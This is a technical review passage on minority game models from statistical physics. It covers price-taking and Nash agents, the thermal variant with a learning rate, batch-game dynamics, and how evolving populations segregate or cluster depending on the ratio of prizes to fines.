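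The two-point error is small compared with the net vote, which is typically about 10 for 101 coin tossers, and it is even smaller by comparison in larger populations. But the error adds up because it always favours the unused table, while the net vote changes sign from round to round and largely averages out. This is why an agent with a better table still uses the worse one in 30 per cent of rounds.

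Marsili and colleagues call such agents price takers, a term from economics for traders who assume their own orders do not move the price. An agent who instead scored each table by the payoff it would really have earned would see the gap change by −∂σ²/∂x_i per round, which differs from the naive gap by the agent's own market impact. If all agents score their tables this way, they lower the variance of the net vote instead of H.

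These agents end up in a Nash equilibrium of the table game, in which nobody would gain by using their other table. Each of them keeps to a single table, because σ² changes in a straight line with any one agent's lean and is therefore lowest at one end. The number of equilibria grows exponentially with N, and starting scores decide which one the population reaches. As σ² has many separate valleys, replicas can settle in different ones, and the simple version of the replica calculation gives only a lower bound on volatility:

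σ²/N ≥ (1 − 1/√(πα))² for α above 1/π, and 0 below

Simulated equilibria lie close to this bound. The bound is 0.19 at α = 1, compared with 0.35 for price takers, and 0.04 at α = 0.5, compared with 0.17. *Replica symmetry breaking in the minority game* shows where the simple calculation fails once agents account for their impact.

If the number of histories is fixed and more agents join, volatility keeps falling among Nash players, but among price takers it falls only until α reaches its critical value. Giving Nash players more tables also lowers volatility, which approaches zero as the number of tables grows. Each price taker has a reason to want more tables, because they help it exploit patterns in the record. But once all price takers have more, the critical α rises above the actual one, and volatility climbs towards the coin-flip benchmark even if agents react slowly. Marsili and colleagues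 compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which each person's reasonable use of a shared resource ruins it for all.

### A small bonus for the table in use

To calculate what their unused tables would really have earned, agents must know how their own choices change the net vote. Marsili and colleagues found a simpler correction, in which agents add a bonus η to the score of the table they have just used. The score gap then grows by g − (1 − η)·x_i per round. The agent with an advantage of 0.4 uses its better table in 70 per cent of rounds without a bonus, in 75 per cent with η = 0.2, and in all rounds once η reaches 0.6.

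A bonus of η = 1 cancels the error and brings the game close to a Nash equilibrium. For an agent facing a stationary population, average payoff never falls as η rises from 0 to 1, so even an agent who adopts the bonus alone does no worse on average. With η above 1, an agent still settles on one table, but it may be the worse one.

Above the critical value of α, volatility falls gradually as the bonus η increases. Below it, even a tiny bonus reduces volatility by a finite amount, and in simulations the drop can reach several orders of magnitude. In this region, as with Ann and Ben, many states have H = 0 but very different amounts of noise from agents switching tables. Without a bonus, the scores don't lead agents to any of these states in particular, but any positive η moves the population towards those in which agents keep to one table.

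Whether histories are real matters far more for agents with a bonus than for price takers. When each agent keeps to one table, the same side always wins after a given history. The real record then settles into a cycle of roughly √P histories, and the others never recur. The agents have far fewer cases to coordinate on, and volatility becomes very small.

### Choosing tables by weighted chance

In *A thermal model for adaptive competition in a market*, Cavagna, Garrahan and colleagues (1999) relaxed the rule that agents always use their top-scoring table. In the form that Marsili and colleagues use, an agent chooses a table with probability proportional to e^(ΓU), where U is the table's score and Γ is the learning rate. With Γ = 1, an agent chooses a table that leads by one point 73 per cent of the time, and one that leads by three points 95 per cent of the time. An infinite Γ gives the original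 game, and with Γ = 0 agents choose between their tables at random. The game is called thermal because 1/Γ acts like a temperature, with higher values making each agent's behaviour more random.

In simulations by Cavagna and colleagues, some randomness was enough to bring volatility at short memories from above the coin-flip benchmark to below it. Hart and colleagues explain this with crowds and anticrowds. If every agent uses its lower-scoring table with probability θ, crowds shrink, anticrowds grow, and volatility is multiplied by (1 − 2θ)². For 101 agents with a memory of two rounds, their upper estimate falls from 8.3 to about 2.1 at θ = 0.25 and below 1 at θ of about 0.33. Simulations follow this formula up to about θ = 0.35 and then level off. At θ = 0.5 the volatility is about 0.8, slightly different from that of coin tossers, because agents choose at random between two fixed tables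 rather than between the two sides.

Researchers then disagreed about whether the learning rate, Γ, matters in the long run. Challet, Marsili and Zecchina, in *Comment on: Thermal model for Adaptive Competition in a Market*, argued that Γ changes only the speed of learning, and that some effects reported at high temperature came from simulations that were too short. Cavagna, Garrahan and colleagues, in *Reply to Comment on "Thermal Model for Adaptive Competition in a Market"*, agreed that the simulations were too short but maintained that temperature sometimes matters. Garrahan, Moro and Sherrington (2000), in *Continuous time dynamics of the Thermal Minority Game*, had already shown that the game's behaviour depends crucially on starting conditions.

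Marsili and Challet later found that each side was partly right. Contrary to the first theory's assumption, random fluctuations in scores persist in large populations, but the average leans still minimise H. Above the critical α, agents' fluctuations are independent, so they leave volatility unchanged at any learning rate. Below it, the fluctuations are correlated. When two agents' tables respond to histories in similar ways, their scores rise and fall together, and a higher learning rate makes this shared movement larger.

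Volatility grows sharply once the learning rate passes a value of about

Γ_c = 4 / [(1 + √α)²·(1 − Q)]

where Q is the average of x_i². Above Γ_c, agents react so strongly to the last result after a given history that they overshoot when that history returns, and the winning side alternates. With α = 0.1 and tied starting scores, Γ_c is about 2.6 when each round adds −a·A/P to a score. Slow learners there have a volatility of about 0.44. Since σ²/N is (1 − Q)/2 for slow learners below the critical α, it can never exceed one half. Very fast learners, by contrast, have a volatility that grows roughly as 1/α, as in the original game.

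Marsili and Challet had to assume that the strength of the random fluctuations is constant, which they could not prove in general. Their predictions nevertheless matched simulations of 160, 320 and 640 agents at α = 0.1 across a wide range of learning rates. They point out that the collective temperature falls as the individual temperature rises, because the whole population fluctuates less when each agent chooses more randomly between its tables.

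### Following the game through time

Minimising H gives only the game's final state, and below the critical α that state depends on how the game reached it. Heimel and Coolen therefore worked out the dynamics directly in *Generating Functional Analysis of the Dynamics of the Batch Minority Game*, using a path-integral method from spin-glass theory. The method adds up all the possible sequences of scores over time and averages the total over all the ways the tables could be dealt.

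A slightly changed version of the game, the batch version, avoids the dispute over how to treat time. Its agents update their scores using an average over all possible histories, instead of after every round. In the limit of infinitely many agents, one representative agent describes the population exactly. The change in this agent's score gap depends on its own past choices and on random noise, whose strength must match the average behavior of such agents.

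Coolen reviews the consequences in *Non-equilibrium statistical mechanics of Minority Games*. Above the critical α, a small disturbance to the agents' scores has a finite total effect on their later choices, and that effect eventually fades. In this range, the equations give the exact share of frozen agents and show how closely an agent's choices of table at two distant times agree. Simulations with 4,000 agents match these results. The total effect becomes infinite at α = 0.3374, the value the replica method had given. Calculating volatility requires further approximations even above this point.

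Below the critical α, the equations for the representative agent are still exact, but nobody had found a general solution for the state it settles into. Heimel and Coolen solved only the limit of very small α. As α falls, volatility grows as 1/α if the agents' initial preferences are weak and shrinks in proportion to α if they are strong. The dividing line is a preference of about 0.242, measured as half the score difference between an agent's two tables. This estimate relies on approximations but agrees with simulations. The theory therefore predicts how volatility scales in the original game with short memories, where herding is worst, but gives no complete formula for it.

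Later work extended the method and the range of games. *Generating functional analysis of Minority Games with real market histories* applies the method to games in which players respond to the true record of past outcomes. Ortisi (2007), in *Polynomial rate convergence to an invariant measure for the continuum time limit*, proved that the continuous-time game with two tables has a stationary distribution and put an upper limit on how the time to reach it grows with the population. *On the transition to efficiency in Minority Games* (2007) distinguishes two ways variants of the game can begin to depend on their starting conditions. In one, predictability falls to zero and the response to a small push becomes infinite, as in the basic game. In the other, the response stays finite and the record remains predictable, as in models of spin glasses.

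## Changing strategy after repeated losses: the population splits, 1999–2000

The agents in these games keep the strategy tables they drew before the first round, however badly the tables do. Johnson, Hui and colleagues (1999), in *Self-Organized Segregation within an Evolving Population*, let agents change strategy after repeated losses. They reduced each agent's strategy to a single number, which the agent redraws once its score falls far enough. In their simulations, most agents ended up near one of two opposite extremes, and the population stayed divided even though individual agents kept changing strategy.

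### One number instead of a table

In this game, which later papers call the evolutionary minority game, all agents share a record of which side won the last time each history came up. With a memory of two rounds, the record has four entries, for example side 1 after 00, side 0 after 01, side 0 after 10 and side 1 after 11. If the last two winners were 0 and then 1, the prediction for the next round is side 0, the entry for 01.

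An agent's follow probability p is the chance that it chooses the predicted side. An agent with p = 1 always follows the prediction, one with p = 0 always does the opposite, and one with p = 1/2 tosses a coin. Johnson and colleagues describe agents near 0 and 1 as extreme and those near 1/2 as cautious. Each round has these steps:

1. The agents look up the side that won the last time the current history came up.
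2. Each agent chooses that side with its own probability p, and the other side otherwise.
3. Agents on the smaller side gain a point, and the others lose one.
4. The new winner replaces the old entry for this history.
5. Any agent whose score has fallen to the failure threshold d, a negative number, draws a new p and starts again from zero.

The new p is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width w centred on the old p. Johnson and colleagues write w, the mutation width, as R. Suppose d = −4, w = 0.2 and Ann has p = 0.05. She changes p when her score first reaches −4, which could be after four losses in a row or after 52 losses and 48 wins. Her new p is drawn from between −0.05 and 0.15, and a draw below zero changes sign, so −0.03 becomes 0.03. With w = 0, p never changes, and with w = 2 the new p does not depend on the old one.

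Unlike an agent with strategy tables, Ann has no alternatives to compare. She knows only that she has lost too many points with her present p, so she changes it by a small random amount.

### The U-shaped composition

Johnson and colleagues simulated 101 agents with d = −4, w = 0.2 and a memory of three rounds, starting from follow probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The composition P(p), the share of the population at each follow probability, became U-shaped, with peaks at 0 and 1 and few agents in between. It took this form from every starting composition they tried. They point out that one might instead expect the agents to stay spread out, since each wants to do the opposite of the others, or to gather around 1/2, since nobody can tell whether the last result will repeat itself.

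This outcome is segregation. Hui, Lo and Johnson (1999), in *Segregation in a competing and evolving population*, stress that agents keep changing their follow probabilities after P(p) has settled.

The average lifespan L(p), the number of rounds an agent keeps a given p, is U-shaped too. Johnson and colleagues compared it with a rough estimate for agents who choose at random. Among 101 such agents, the two sides differ by about √101, or 10, so the population loses about 10 points a round and each agent about a tenth of a point. An agent would take about 40 rounds to lose four points. The average of L(p) in the simulation was about twice that. This comparison overstates the simulated agents' advantage a little, because random choosers in a population of 101 lose only 0.080 points a round on average, which gives a lifespan of 50 rounds.

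Hui and colleagues repeated the simulation with thresholds d from −1 to −9, widths from 0.1 to 2, memories from one to eight rounds and populations from 11 to 81, and found the same composition throughout. With a more negative threshold, agents changed strategy less often, so the population took longer to reach that composition. Lifespans were proportional to |d|, which implies that agents changed when their score reached d. The 1999 papers say agents change when their score falls below d, but that takes one more loss and would make lifespans proportional to |d| + 1.

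### Why the memory has no effect

The memory length m makes almost no difference here, unlike in the game with strategy tables. Johnson and colleagues got essentially the same composition of the population when they either never updated the record or filled it at random in each round.

Burgos and Ceva (2000), in *Self organization in a minority game*, removed the record, so that p is the chance of choosing side 1. With 101 agents, 100,000 rounds and 10,000 repetitions, the composition was indistinguishable from that of the original game. Since everyone in the original game consults the same entry, the record only determines which side counts as "predicted" in a given round, and swapping the labels changes nobody's chance of winning. For the same reason, agents with p and 1 − p do equally well, so P(p) is symmetric about 1/2. Unlike Cavagna's agents with strategy tables, these agents do not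 need a shared history.

The memory matters again if agents do not share their predictions. In *Evolutionary minority game with heterogeneous strategy distribution*, Lo, Lim and colleagues gave each agent its own fixed, randomly drawn strategy table, which the agent followed with probability p. With m = 1 the composition resembled the original one, but it flattened as m rose to 10. When there are many possible tables, few agents hold the same table or its opposite, so each agent's choice is nearly random relative to the others' choices, whatever its p.

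### How evenly the crowd divides

Segregation also helps the two sides to balance. Burgos, Ceva and Perazzo, in *Thermal Treatment of the Minority Game*, worked out the average squared distance of the attendance from its target when each agent decides independently with its own p. Written as the volatility of the net vote, with ⟨ ⟩ for an average over all agents, their result is

σ²/N = 4⟨p(1 − p)⟩ + 4N(⟨p⟩ − 1/2)²

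The first part comes from the agents' own randomness, which is greatest at p = 1/2 and absent at p = 0 and p = 1. The second part is zero if the average p is exactly 1/2. The total is 1, the usual benchmark, for coin tossers and 2/3 for an even spread of follow probabilities. If half the agents had p = 0 and half had p = 1, both parts would be close to zero.

The simulated populations fall well short of that ideal. Ceva (1999), in *Self-organization, resources and strategies in a minority game*, counted winners among 101 agents and found that about 47 per cent won in an average round. The best possible figure is 49.5 per cent, and coin tossing gives 46.0. By the formula above, an even spread of follow probabilities would give 46.8 per cent. The population therefore does slightly better than chance, and much of the improvement comes simply from agents having different follow probabilities.

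### Three agents

Johnson and colleagues illustrated why segregation is advantageous with the smallest possible game, in which three agents each have a p of 0, 1/2 or 1. If there is one agent at each value, the two extreme agents always choose opposite sides. The agent at 1/2 joins one of them and makes that side the majority, so it loses every round. Each extreme agent wins half the time.

There are 3³ = 27 ways to assign the three values, which fall into six kinds:

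| Agents | Number of ways | Payoff of extreme agents | Payoff of cautious agents | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at each value | 6 | 0, 0 | −1 | −1/3 |
| Two at one end, one at the other | 6 | −1, −1, +1 | | −1/3 |
| Two cautious, one extreme | 6 | −1/2 | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2 |
| All cautious | 1 | | −1/2 each | −1/2 |
| Two at the same end, one cautious | 6 | −1, −1 | 0 | −2/3 |
| All at the same end | 2 | −1 each | | −1 |

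At most one of three agents can win, so the best possible average is −1/3. In the 12 arrangements that reach it, p = 0 and p = 1 each occur 15 times and p = 1/2 occurs 6 times. The composition P(0) : P(1/2) : P(1) would be 2.5 : 1 : 2.5 if the population spent all its time in those arrangements, and 1 : 1 : 1 if it visited all 27 equally often.

As an intermediate case, Johnson and colleagues weighted each arrangement by its average points and got 1.1 : 1 : 1.1. Hod and Nakar, in *Self-Segregation vs. Clustering in the Evolutionary Minority Game*, state the weight explicitly as the inverse of the average loss, so an arrangement that loses a third of a point counts three times as much as one that loses a whole point. The weights add up to 63 for each end and 57 for the middle, a ratio of about 1.1, as in the original paper. Hod and Nakar also left out the arrangements in which the average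 p is below 1/3 or above 2/3, which lowers the totals to 51 and 48 and the ratio to about 1.06.

Johnson and colleagues argue that any sensible weighting in favour of the more profitable arrangements makes the composition uneven. But they chose the weights rather than deriving them from the rules of the game, in which an agent changes strategy because of its own score, not the population's average. With one agent at each value, the cautious agent reaches −4 after four rounds and changes strategy, although this arrangement is among the best for the population. Two agents at one end and one at the other give the same best average, and both members of the pair reach −4 after four rounds. If all three are cautious, the population's average is worse, but an agent lasts eight rounds on average before changing. The ratios therefore show which arrangements would benefit the population, but are weak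 evidence of how often those arrangements occur.

Burgos and Ceva simulated three agents whose follow probability p could take any value, using the real scoring rule, and found strong peaks at both ends of the range. They also explain why the middle empties. If the three values of p are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the agent in the middle wins 9 per cent of rounds and the other two win 41 per cent each. The middle agent therefore changes its p most often, until it is near 0 or 1.

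### The cost of taking part

In *Theory of the evolutionary minority game*, Lo, Hui and Johnson derived a formula for an agent's chance of winning, given its p, in larger populations. They did this by comparing the choices of all N agents with those of the other N − 1. Comparing a player with a bystander gives the same formula, and they also use the bystander to interpret it.

Suppose Ann is one of 101 players and Ben bets on the result without playing. He has the same p as Ann but makes his own random draw each round. The prediction is right half the time in the long run, so Ben wins half his bets whatever his p is.

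As with the coin tossers, Ann's own choice affects the result only when the other 100 players split evenly, and she then always loses. In all other cases she and Ben are equally likely to be right. When the others split evenly, Ben wins his bet if he chose the side that Ann did not choose, which has a chance of 2p(1 − p). With G as the chance that the others split evenly, Ann's chance of winning is

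τ(p) = 1/2 − 2p(1 − p)·G

The second term is her market impact, the amount by which her own choice lowers her chance of winning. It is G/2 at p = 1/2 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1.

An agent who always follows the prediction adds to the crowd like any other, but has no market impact because the rest of the population already makes up for its choice. In a balanced population, the predicted side gets 50.5 of the 101 agents on average. If one agent, Ann, always follows, the other 100 contribute 49.5 on average, and she wins when 49 or fewer of them follow, which happens half the time. If Ann tosses a coin, the others contribute 50 on average. Their most likely split is then 50–50, in which case she loses whichever side she joins.

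The formula requires the two sides to win equally often. In *Evolutionary freezing in a competitive population*, Johnson, Leonard and colleagues applied the same rules to a bar whose capacity differs from half the population. When the capacity exceeded about 75 per cent of the population, all agents ended up with p above 1/2 and won often enough never to change again.

### From winning chances to a composition

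An agent gains a point with probability τ and loses one with probability 1 − τ, so it loses 1 − 2τ points per round on average. Its average lifespan is therefore

L(p) = |d| / (1 − 2τ(p)) = |d| / (4p(1 − p)·G)

D'hulst and Rodgers (1999), in *The Hamming Distance in the Minority Game*, were the first to show that the population's composition follows from the agents' lifespans. They treated changes of p as a diffusion process, in which agents spread out from wherever they change most often. An agent at 0.30 who changes is as likely to land near 0.35 as an agent at 0.35 is to land near 0.30, so the flows cancel, as they must in the stationary state, only if the same number of agents leave each p per round. That number is proportional to P(p)/L(p), so P(p) must be proportional to L(p).

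D'hulst and Rodgers had an agent lose 1/2 − τ points a round, half the correct amount, so the lifespans they calculated are twice as long as they should be. This factor of two cancels when P(p) is scaled to add up to 1. Their estimate of τ is a bigger problem, because they derived it for agents with their own strategy tables. The estimate is very small over a wide range around p = 1/2, which gives P(p) a flat bottom that the simulations of Lo and colleagues do not have.

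The remaining difficulty is that the winning chances depend on G, which depends on the composition that one wants to calculate. Lo and colleagues solved this by repetition:

1. Assume a composition P(p).
2. Calculate the average and variance of the number of agents on the predicted side, and take its distribution to be bell-shaped.
3. Work out the winning chance τ(p) from this distribution.
4. Set the new P(p) in proportion to 1/(1/2 − τ(p)), and scale it to add up to 1.
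5. Start again with the new composition, until it stops changing.

For 101 agents spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of p(1 − p) is 1/6. The variance of the number on the predicted side is then 101/6, or 16.8, and G is about 1/√(2π·16.8), or 0.097. With d = −4 the first pass gives these values:

| Follow probability | Chance of winning | Average lifespan in rounds | P(p) relative to the centre |
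|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45.1% | 41 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 45.9% | 49 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 48.3% | 114 | 2.8 |
| 0.02 | 49.6% | 525 | 12.8 |
| 0 | 50% | infinite | infinite |

The chance of winning varies by only five percentage points, but lifespans differ enormously. An agent changes only when its losses exceed its wins by four, so its lifespan depends on the small difference between its chances of losing and winning. If agents changed after every loss, an extreme agent would last 2 rounds on average and a cautious one 1.8, and the population would hardly segregate. Segregation also depends on each win cancelling exactly one loss, and fines larger than prizes can reverse it.

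Because G is nearly the same for all agents, it drops out when P(p) is scaled. From a balanced start, the composition reaches its final shape of 1/(p(1 − p)) after the first pass, and only the lifespans change after that. If the start is not balanced, the bystander's chance of winning is no longer one half. When the average p is above 1/2, agents who usually follow the prediction lose more often, so the next pass shifts P(p) towards lower values of p.

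Lo and colleagues' results for composition and lifespan agreed well with simulations of 51 and 101 agents. They consider the winning chance a stricter test, since quite different forms of τ(p) lead to similar compositions. Their calculated chances also agreed with simulations of 51, 101 and 201 agents. Market impact decreases roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of agents, so lifespans grow with the population while the composition hardly changes. Burgos and Ceva found that the peaks at 101 agents were already close to their limiting height for very large populations.

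### What keeps the peaks finite

According to the formula, agents with p exactly 0 or 1 never have to change on average. The curve 1/(p(1 − p)) rises so steeply towards these ends that the area under it is infinite, so it can be scaled to add up to 1 only if it is cut off before them. With cutoffs at 0.01 and 0.99, about 52 per cent of the agents are within 0.1 of 0 or 1. With cutoffs at 0.001 and 0.999, the share is 68 per cent.

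With the cut at 0.01, the second pass gives a G of 0.122, and L(p) averaged over all follow probabilities is about 77 rounds, close to the roughly 80 rounds in the simulation by Johnson and colleagues. The agreement supports the theory for most values of p, but the choice of cut is arbitrary, and Lo and colleagues do not discuss what limits the peaks.

An agent who wins exactly half the time has an infinite average lifespan but is still certain to reach −4 at some point, because its score is a fair random walk. Hod's *Time-Dependent Random Walks and the Theory of Complex Adaptive Systems* gives the chance that such a walk has not yet reached its floor after t rounds. For a floor four points down it is about 3.2/√t, which is 32 per cent after 100 rounds and 1 per cent after 100,000. The average is infinite only because a few agents last extremely long. In a simulation of 100,000 rounds, where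 no lifespan can be longer than that, the average is about 2,000. The survivors are agents who built up a large score early, and Burgos and colleagues describe players with large scores as essentially frozen.

Simulation length alone would not give a stable peak, however, because agents would keep collecting slowly at the ends for as long as the simulation ran. Real populations also depart from the balance the formula assumes. In *Theory of Phase Transition in the Evolutionary Minority Game*, Chen, Wang and Yuan analysed a simplified population with only three follow probabilities, 0, 1/2 and 1. The agents at 0 always oppose those at 1, so if the two groups differ in size, the smaller one wins more often.

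Suppose that 33 of 101 agents are cautious, 30 have p = 0 and 38 have p = 1. The smaller extreme group wins about 92 per cent of rounds, so its members gain 0.84 points per round on average and those of the larger group lose 0.84. Since the losing group has eight more members, the 68 extreme agents together lose an average of 0.098 points each. The formulas of Chen and colleagues give the following average payoffs when a win and a loss count equally:

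| Agents at p = 0 and p = 1 | Extreme agents | Cautious agents |
|---|---|---|
| 34 and 34 | 0 | −0.139 |
| 32 and 36 | −0.030 | −0.109 |
| 30 and 38 | −0.098 | −0.053 |
| 28 and 40 | −0.170 | −0.016 |

A cautious agent does worst when the extreme groups are equal, because its own choice then most often decides the round. As the groups become more unequal, its market impact shrinks and the extreme agents lose more. With a difference of four, extreme agents last about 130 rounds on average and cautious ones 37, and the peaks are high but finite. With a difference of eight, the cautious agents do better.

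This is consistent with the formula of Lo and colleagues. An agent that stayed at p = 0 permanently would win half its rounds, since each extreme group is the smaller one half the time. But each group is largest when it is losing, so the win rate averaged over the agents in it at the time falls below one half.

The height of the peaks therefore depends on how unequal the groups usually become. Chen and colleagues estimated this inequality from the rate at which extreme agents change strategy when a loss lowers their score by more than a win raises it. In the original game, wins and losses change the score by equal amounts, so their estimate of the rate is zero and gives no peak height.

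Nakar and Hod, in *Temporal oscillations and phase transitions in the evolutionary minority game*, measured the imbalance more directly. In a simulation of 10,001 agents with d = −4, the chance of winning at p = 0 swung about 0.3 above and below one half, with a period of about 40 rounds. At p = 1/2 it stayed close to one half. They attribute the swings to the delay between losing and changing. While most agents are below 1/2, those agents lose, and after some rounds many of them change to a higher p. When the average p passes 1/2, the agents above 1/2 begin to lose, but they still have points from their earlier wins. Agents below 1/2 have few points left and keep moving up, so the population overshoots.

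An extreme agent loses about seven or eight points in a bad spell of 20 rounds during such a swing, enough to make it change strategy unless it has points saved up. Nakar and Hod conclude that the assumption of a stationary state is only marginally justified in the original game. The population's composition is stable when averaged over many rounds, but one peak may be larger than the other at any moment.

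This may also explain a disagreement about the mutation width. Hui and colleagues found that the width made no difference to P(p). Johnson and colleagues had found the agents furthest apart at a width of about 0.5. Burgos and colleagues found sharper peaks for narrower widths, and in their simulations fluctuations in the average p grew nearly in proportion to the width, up to a width of about 1. An agent who moves further in one step shifts the balance more, and the imbalance hurts extreme agents. But Burgos and colleagues mostly simulated a bar with room for 60 per cent of the population, and their agents changed as soon as their score fell below zero, so the results are not strictly comparable.

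In a sharper test, Ceva changed the rule so that an agent who fails moves to the neighbourhood of 1 − p instead of staying near p. After failing, an agent who has always followed the prediction will nearly always oppose it. Segregation almost vanished, and the composition stayed close to the even spread at the start of the simulation. Market impact is no smaller under this rule, and moves between any two values of p are still equally likely in both directions, so P(p) should still be proportional to lifespan. Extreme agents must therefore have lost their longer lifespans. An agent who crosses from one extreme group to the other changes the difference between the groups' sizes by two at once, whereas an agent taking small steps needs many changes of strategy to cross.

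## When losing costs more than winning pays: the population clusters, 2002–2004

In the original evolutionary game, a win and a loss change an agent's score by the same amount, so an agent who wins half its rounds can keep its strategy for a very long time. In 2002 Hod and Nakar gave each winner R points instead of one, while each loser still lost one point. They argued that R, the prize-to-fine ratio, is often below 1 in real situations. For example, a temporary worker who gets stuck in traffic may lose the job, but one who arrives on time earns only a day's pay.

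An agent's score falls on average if it wins less than 1/(1 + R) of its rounds. With R = 0.971, that is 50.7 per cent. On average, an agent that wins exactly half its rounds loses (1 − R)/2 points a round, or 0.0145, and reaches a failure threshold of −4 after about 276 rounds.

### From two peaks to one

Hod and Nakar simulated 10,001 agents with d = −4 and averaged ten runs of 100,000 rounds for each value of R:

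| R | Composition |
|---|---|
| 1 | U-shaped, with peaks at p = 0 and p = 1 |
| 0.992 | M-shaped, with a peak some way in from each end and the fewest agents at 0 and 1 |
| 0.971 | One peak, at p = 1/2 |

A prize 3 per cent smaller than the fine (R = 0.971) was enough to turn segregation into clustering, although the central peak was lower than the two end peaks at R = 1.

Lo and colleagues' theory does not predict this change. For 10,001 agents spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formula gives an agent at p = 1/2 a 49.5 per cent chance of winning and an agent at p = 0 a 50 per cent chance. With R = 0.971 and d = −4, the agent at p = 1/2 would last about 166 rounds and the agent at p = 0 about 276. By this theory the population should still segregate, though less strongly than at R = 1, but the simulated population clustered.

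Hod and Nakar extended the three-agent example of the original paper to other values of R, again weighting each arrangement by the inverse of its average loss. The ends and the middle are then equally popular at R = 5/7 (about 0.71), and the middle is more popular at lower R. These weights have the same weakness as before, but a lower R favours the middle in both the example and the larger simulations.

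Clustered agents also split unevenly between the two sides. In populations of 1,001 agents, fewer agents won at low R than if everyone had tossed a coin. The extra losses come from movements of the average p, since agents would do as well as coin tossers if every p were exactly 1/2. By the volatility formula in the previous section, an average p of 0.52 among 1,001 agents adds 1.6 to the volatility, more than the coin-flip benchmark. Hod and Nakar instead attribute the extra losses to "panic" and "confusion".

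The number of winners was highest when R was slightly above 1. If 1,001 agents split as evenly as possible, 500 win and 501 lose, so the population breaks even at R = 1.002. Agents who toss coins win only 48.7 per cent of the time and break even at about R = 1.05. Between these two values, a population stops losing points only if it splits more evenly than it would by chance, so agents keep changing strategy until it does. At much higher values, agents can keep almost any strategy, and the two sides were less even than when follow probabilities were spread evenly. Yuan and Chen, in *Evolutionary Dynamics and the Phase Structure of the Minority Game*, also found a best R slightly above 1 when agents hold strategy tables and replace them after heavy losses. When R was above that value, the average score rose indefinitely.

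### Why Hod and Nakar denied a steady state

Hod and Nakar found that the average p swings around 1/2, with larger and faster swings at lower R, whereas Lo and colleagues assumed that the population's composition stays the same from round to round. At R = 1, as the previous section described, the chance of winning at p = 0 swings about 0.3 above and below one half over about 40 rounds. Nakar and Hod found that at R = 0.8 it swings between 0 and 1, and a full swing takes only about 10 rounds. The period is probably shorter because, with a smaller prize, agents save fewer points while their side is winning and so change sooner after it begins to lose.

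A small shift in the average p can greatly change an agent's chance of winning. Among 10,001 agents spread evenly between 0 and 1, the number who follow the prediction varies by about 41 from round to round. If the average p rises by 0.01, 100 more agents follow it on average, and an agent at p = 0 then wins about 99 per cent of the time.

Hod and Nakar concluded that a population with a low R never reaches a steady state, and that the theory of Lo and colleagues does not apply to it. Hod and Nakar's curves for P(p) are averages over 100,000 rounds, which cover thousands of swings. Metzler and Horn, in *Evolutionary Minority Games*, accept that the swings occur and call a composition stationary only in this averaged sense. Hod and Nakar's conclusion therefore applies to the composition at any one moment. The long-run shares, which the simulations measured, can still settle.

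To explain why swings hurt extreme agents only when R is low, Nakar and Hod compared two idealised agents. Agent A stands for the extreme agents and wins every second round. Agent B stands for the cautious ones and wins each round with probability 0.495. With R = 1 and d = −4, A's wins and losses cancel, so it never changes strategy, while B loses an average of 0.01 points a round and keeps its strategy for 400 rounds on average. With R = 0 and d = −1, an agent changes strategy at its first loss. A then keeps its strategy for one round if it starts with a loss and two if it starts with a win, an average of 1.5. B keeps its strategy for 1.98 rounds on average, because it sometimes wins several times in a row.

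When prizes are smaller than fines, an agent survives for long only if it wins clearly more often than it loses. Agent A can never do that because its wins and losses alternate, but B occasionally does it by luck.

Hod modelled an agent's score as a random walk that ends at the failure threshold. The score's chance of rising alternates each round between 1/2 + s and 1/2 − s. At R = 1 the chance of surviving t rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, and larger swings make survival more likely. For d = −4, a swing of s = 0.3 makes long survival 25 per cent more likely than no swing. For R below 1 the chance of survival shrinks exponentially, and larger swings make it shrink faster.

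Market impact works in the other direction, because it lowers the chance of winning most at p = 1/2. If it equals k·p(1 − p), and s is the swing at p = 0, Hod's two critical values of R can be written as

R₁ = 1 − k·(1/(2s²) − 2)

R₂ = 1 − k·(1/(2s²) − 1)

The composition has a U shape above R₁, an M shape between R₁ and R₂, and a single central peak below R₂. Since k shrinks as 1/√N, both values approach 1 as the population grows, and the range for the M shape disappears.

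For 10,001 agents spread evenly, the formula of Lo and colleagues gives a k of about 0.0195. With s = 0.45, the value in Hod's illustration, the M shape should appear for R between 0.971 and 0.991, close to where the distribution changed shape in the simulations. But with the swing of 0.3 that Nakar and Hod measured at R = 1, R₁ drops to 0.93. The theory takes the size of the swings as given, so it explains their effect on agents but doesn't predict where the change occurs. It also lets an agent's luck change every round, whereas the simulated swings last 10 to 40 rounds, long enough for a single bad spell to push an agent's score below d = −4.

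### Does the effect come from how agents draw a new strategy?

Burgos, Ceva and Perazzo, in *Comment on "Self-Segregation versus Clustering in the Evolutionary Minority Game"*, pointed out that earlier simulations with R below 1 had not produced clustering. In one of these, reported in *Dynamical quenching and annealing in self-organization multiagent models* (2000), they had found compositions barely peaked at the ends. They traced the difference to a rule that Hod had described to them privately and that the 2002 paper did not mention. Under this rule, an agent that failed drew its new p from the whole range between 0 and 1 instead of a narrow range around its old p.

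They reran the game with 10,001 agents and d = −4 under both rules, for a million rounds and 100 repetitions. In the gradual version, the mutation width w was 0.2, and values drawn below 0 or above 1 were reflected back into the range. They concluded that the new rule was mainly responsible for the clustering, and that when agents change gradually, the average p does not oscillate for R below 1. They added that clustering is always much weaker than segregation and vanishes as R approaches zero.

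The last point follows from the rules. If R is zero, wins earn nothing, and an agent with d = −4 changes strategy after its fourth loss. Nakar and Hod's agent B would then keep its strategy for 7.9 rounds on average and agent A for 7.5, so neither kind of strategy can gain much of a lead.

In reply, Hod and Nakar tested narrow draws themselves in *Strategy updating rules and strategy distributions in dynamical multiagent systems*, treating the ends of the range in two ways. If Ann has p = 0.05 and draws −0.03, she gets 0.03 under the reflecting rule. Under the periodic rule, which joins the two ends into a circle, she gets 0.97 and moves from one extreme group to the other.

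With R = 0.8 and w = 0.2, the periodic rule gave peaks at 0.1 and 0.9, a nearly flat stretch between them and few agents at the ends. The reflecting rule gave an almost flat composition, but Hod and Nakar still found regular swings in the winning chance at p = 0, smaller and slower than before. Burgos and colleagues had looked at the average p, where such swings are hard to see because, as calculated above, a shift of 0.01 is enough to make an extreme agent win almost every round. They interpreted the movement of the average as random, like thermal noise, while Hod and Nakar interpreted it as oscillation with a definite period.

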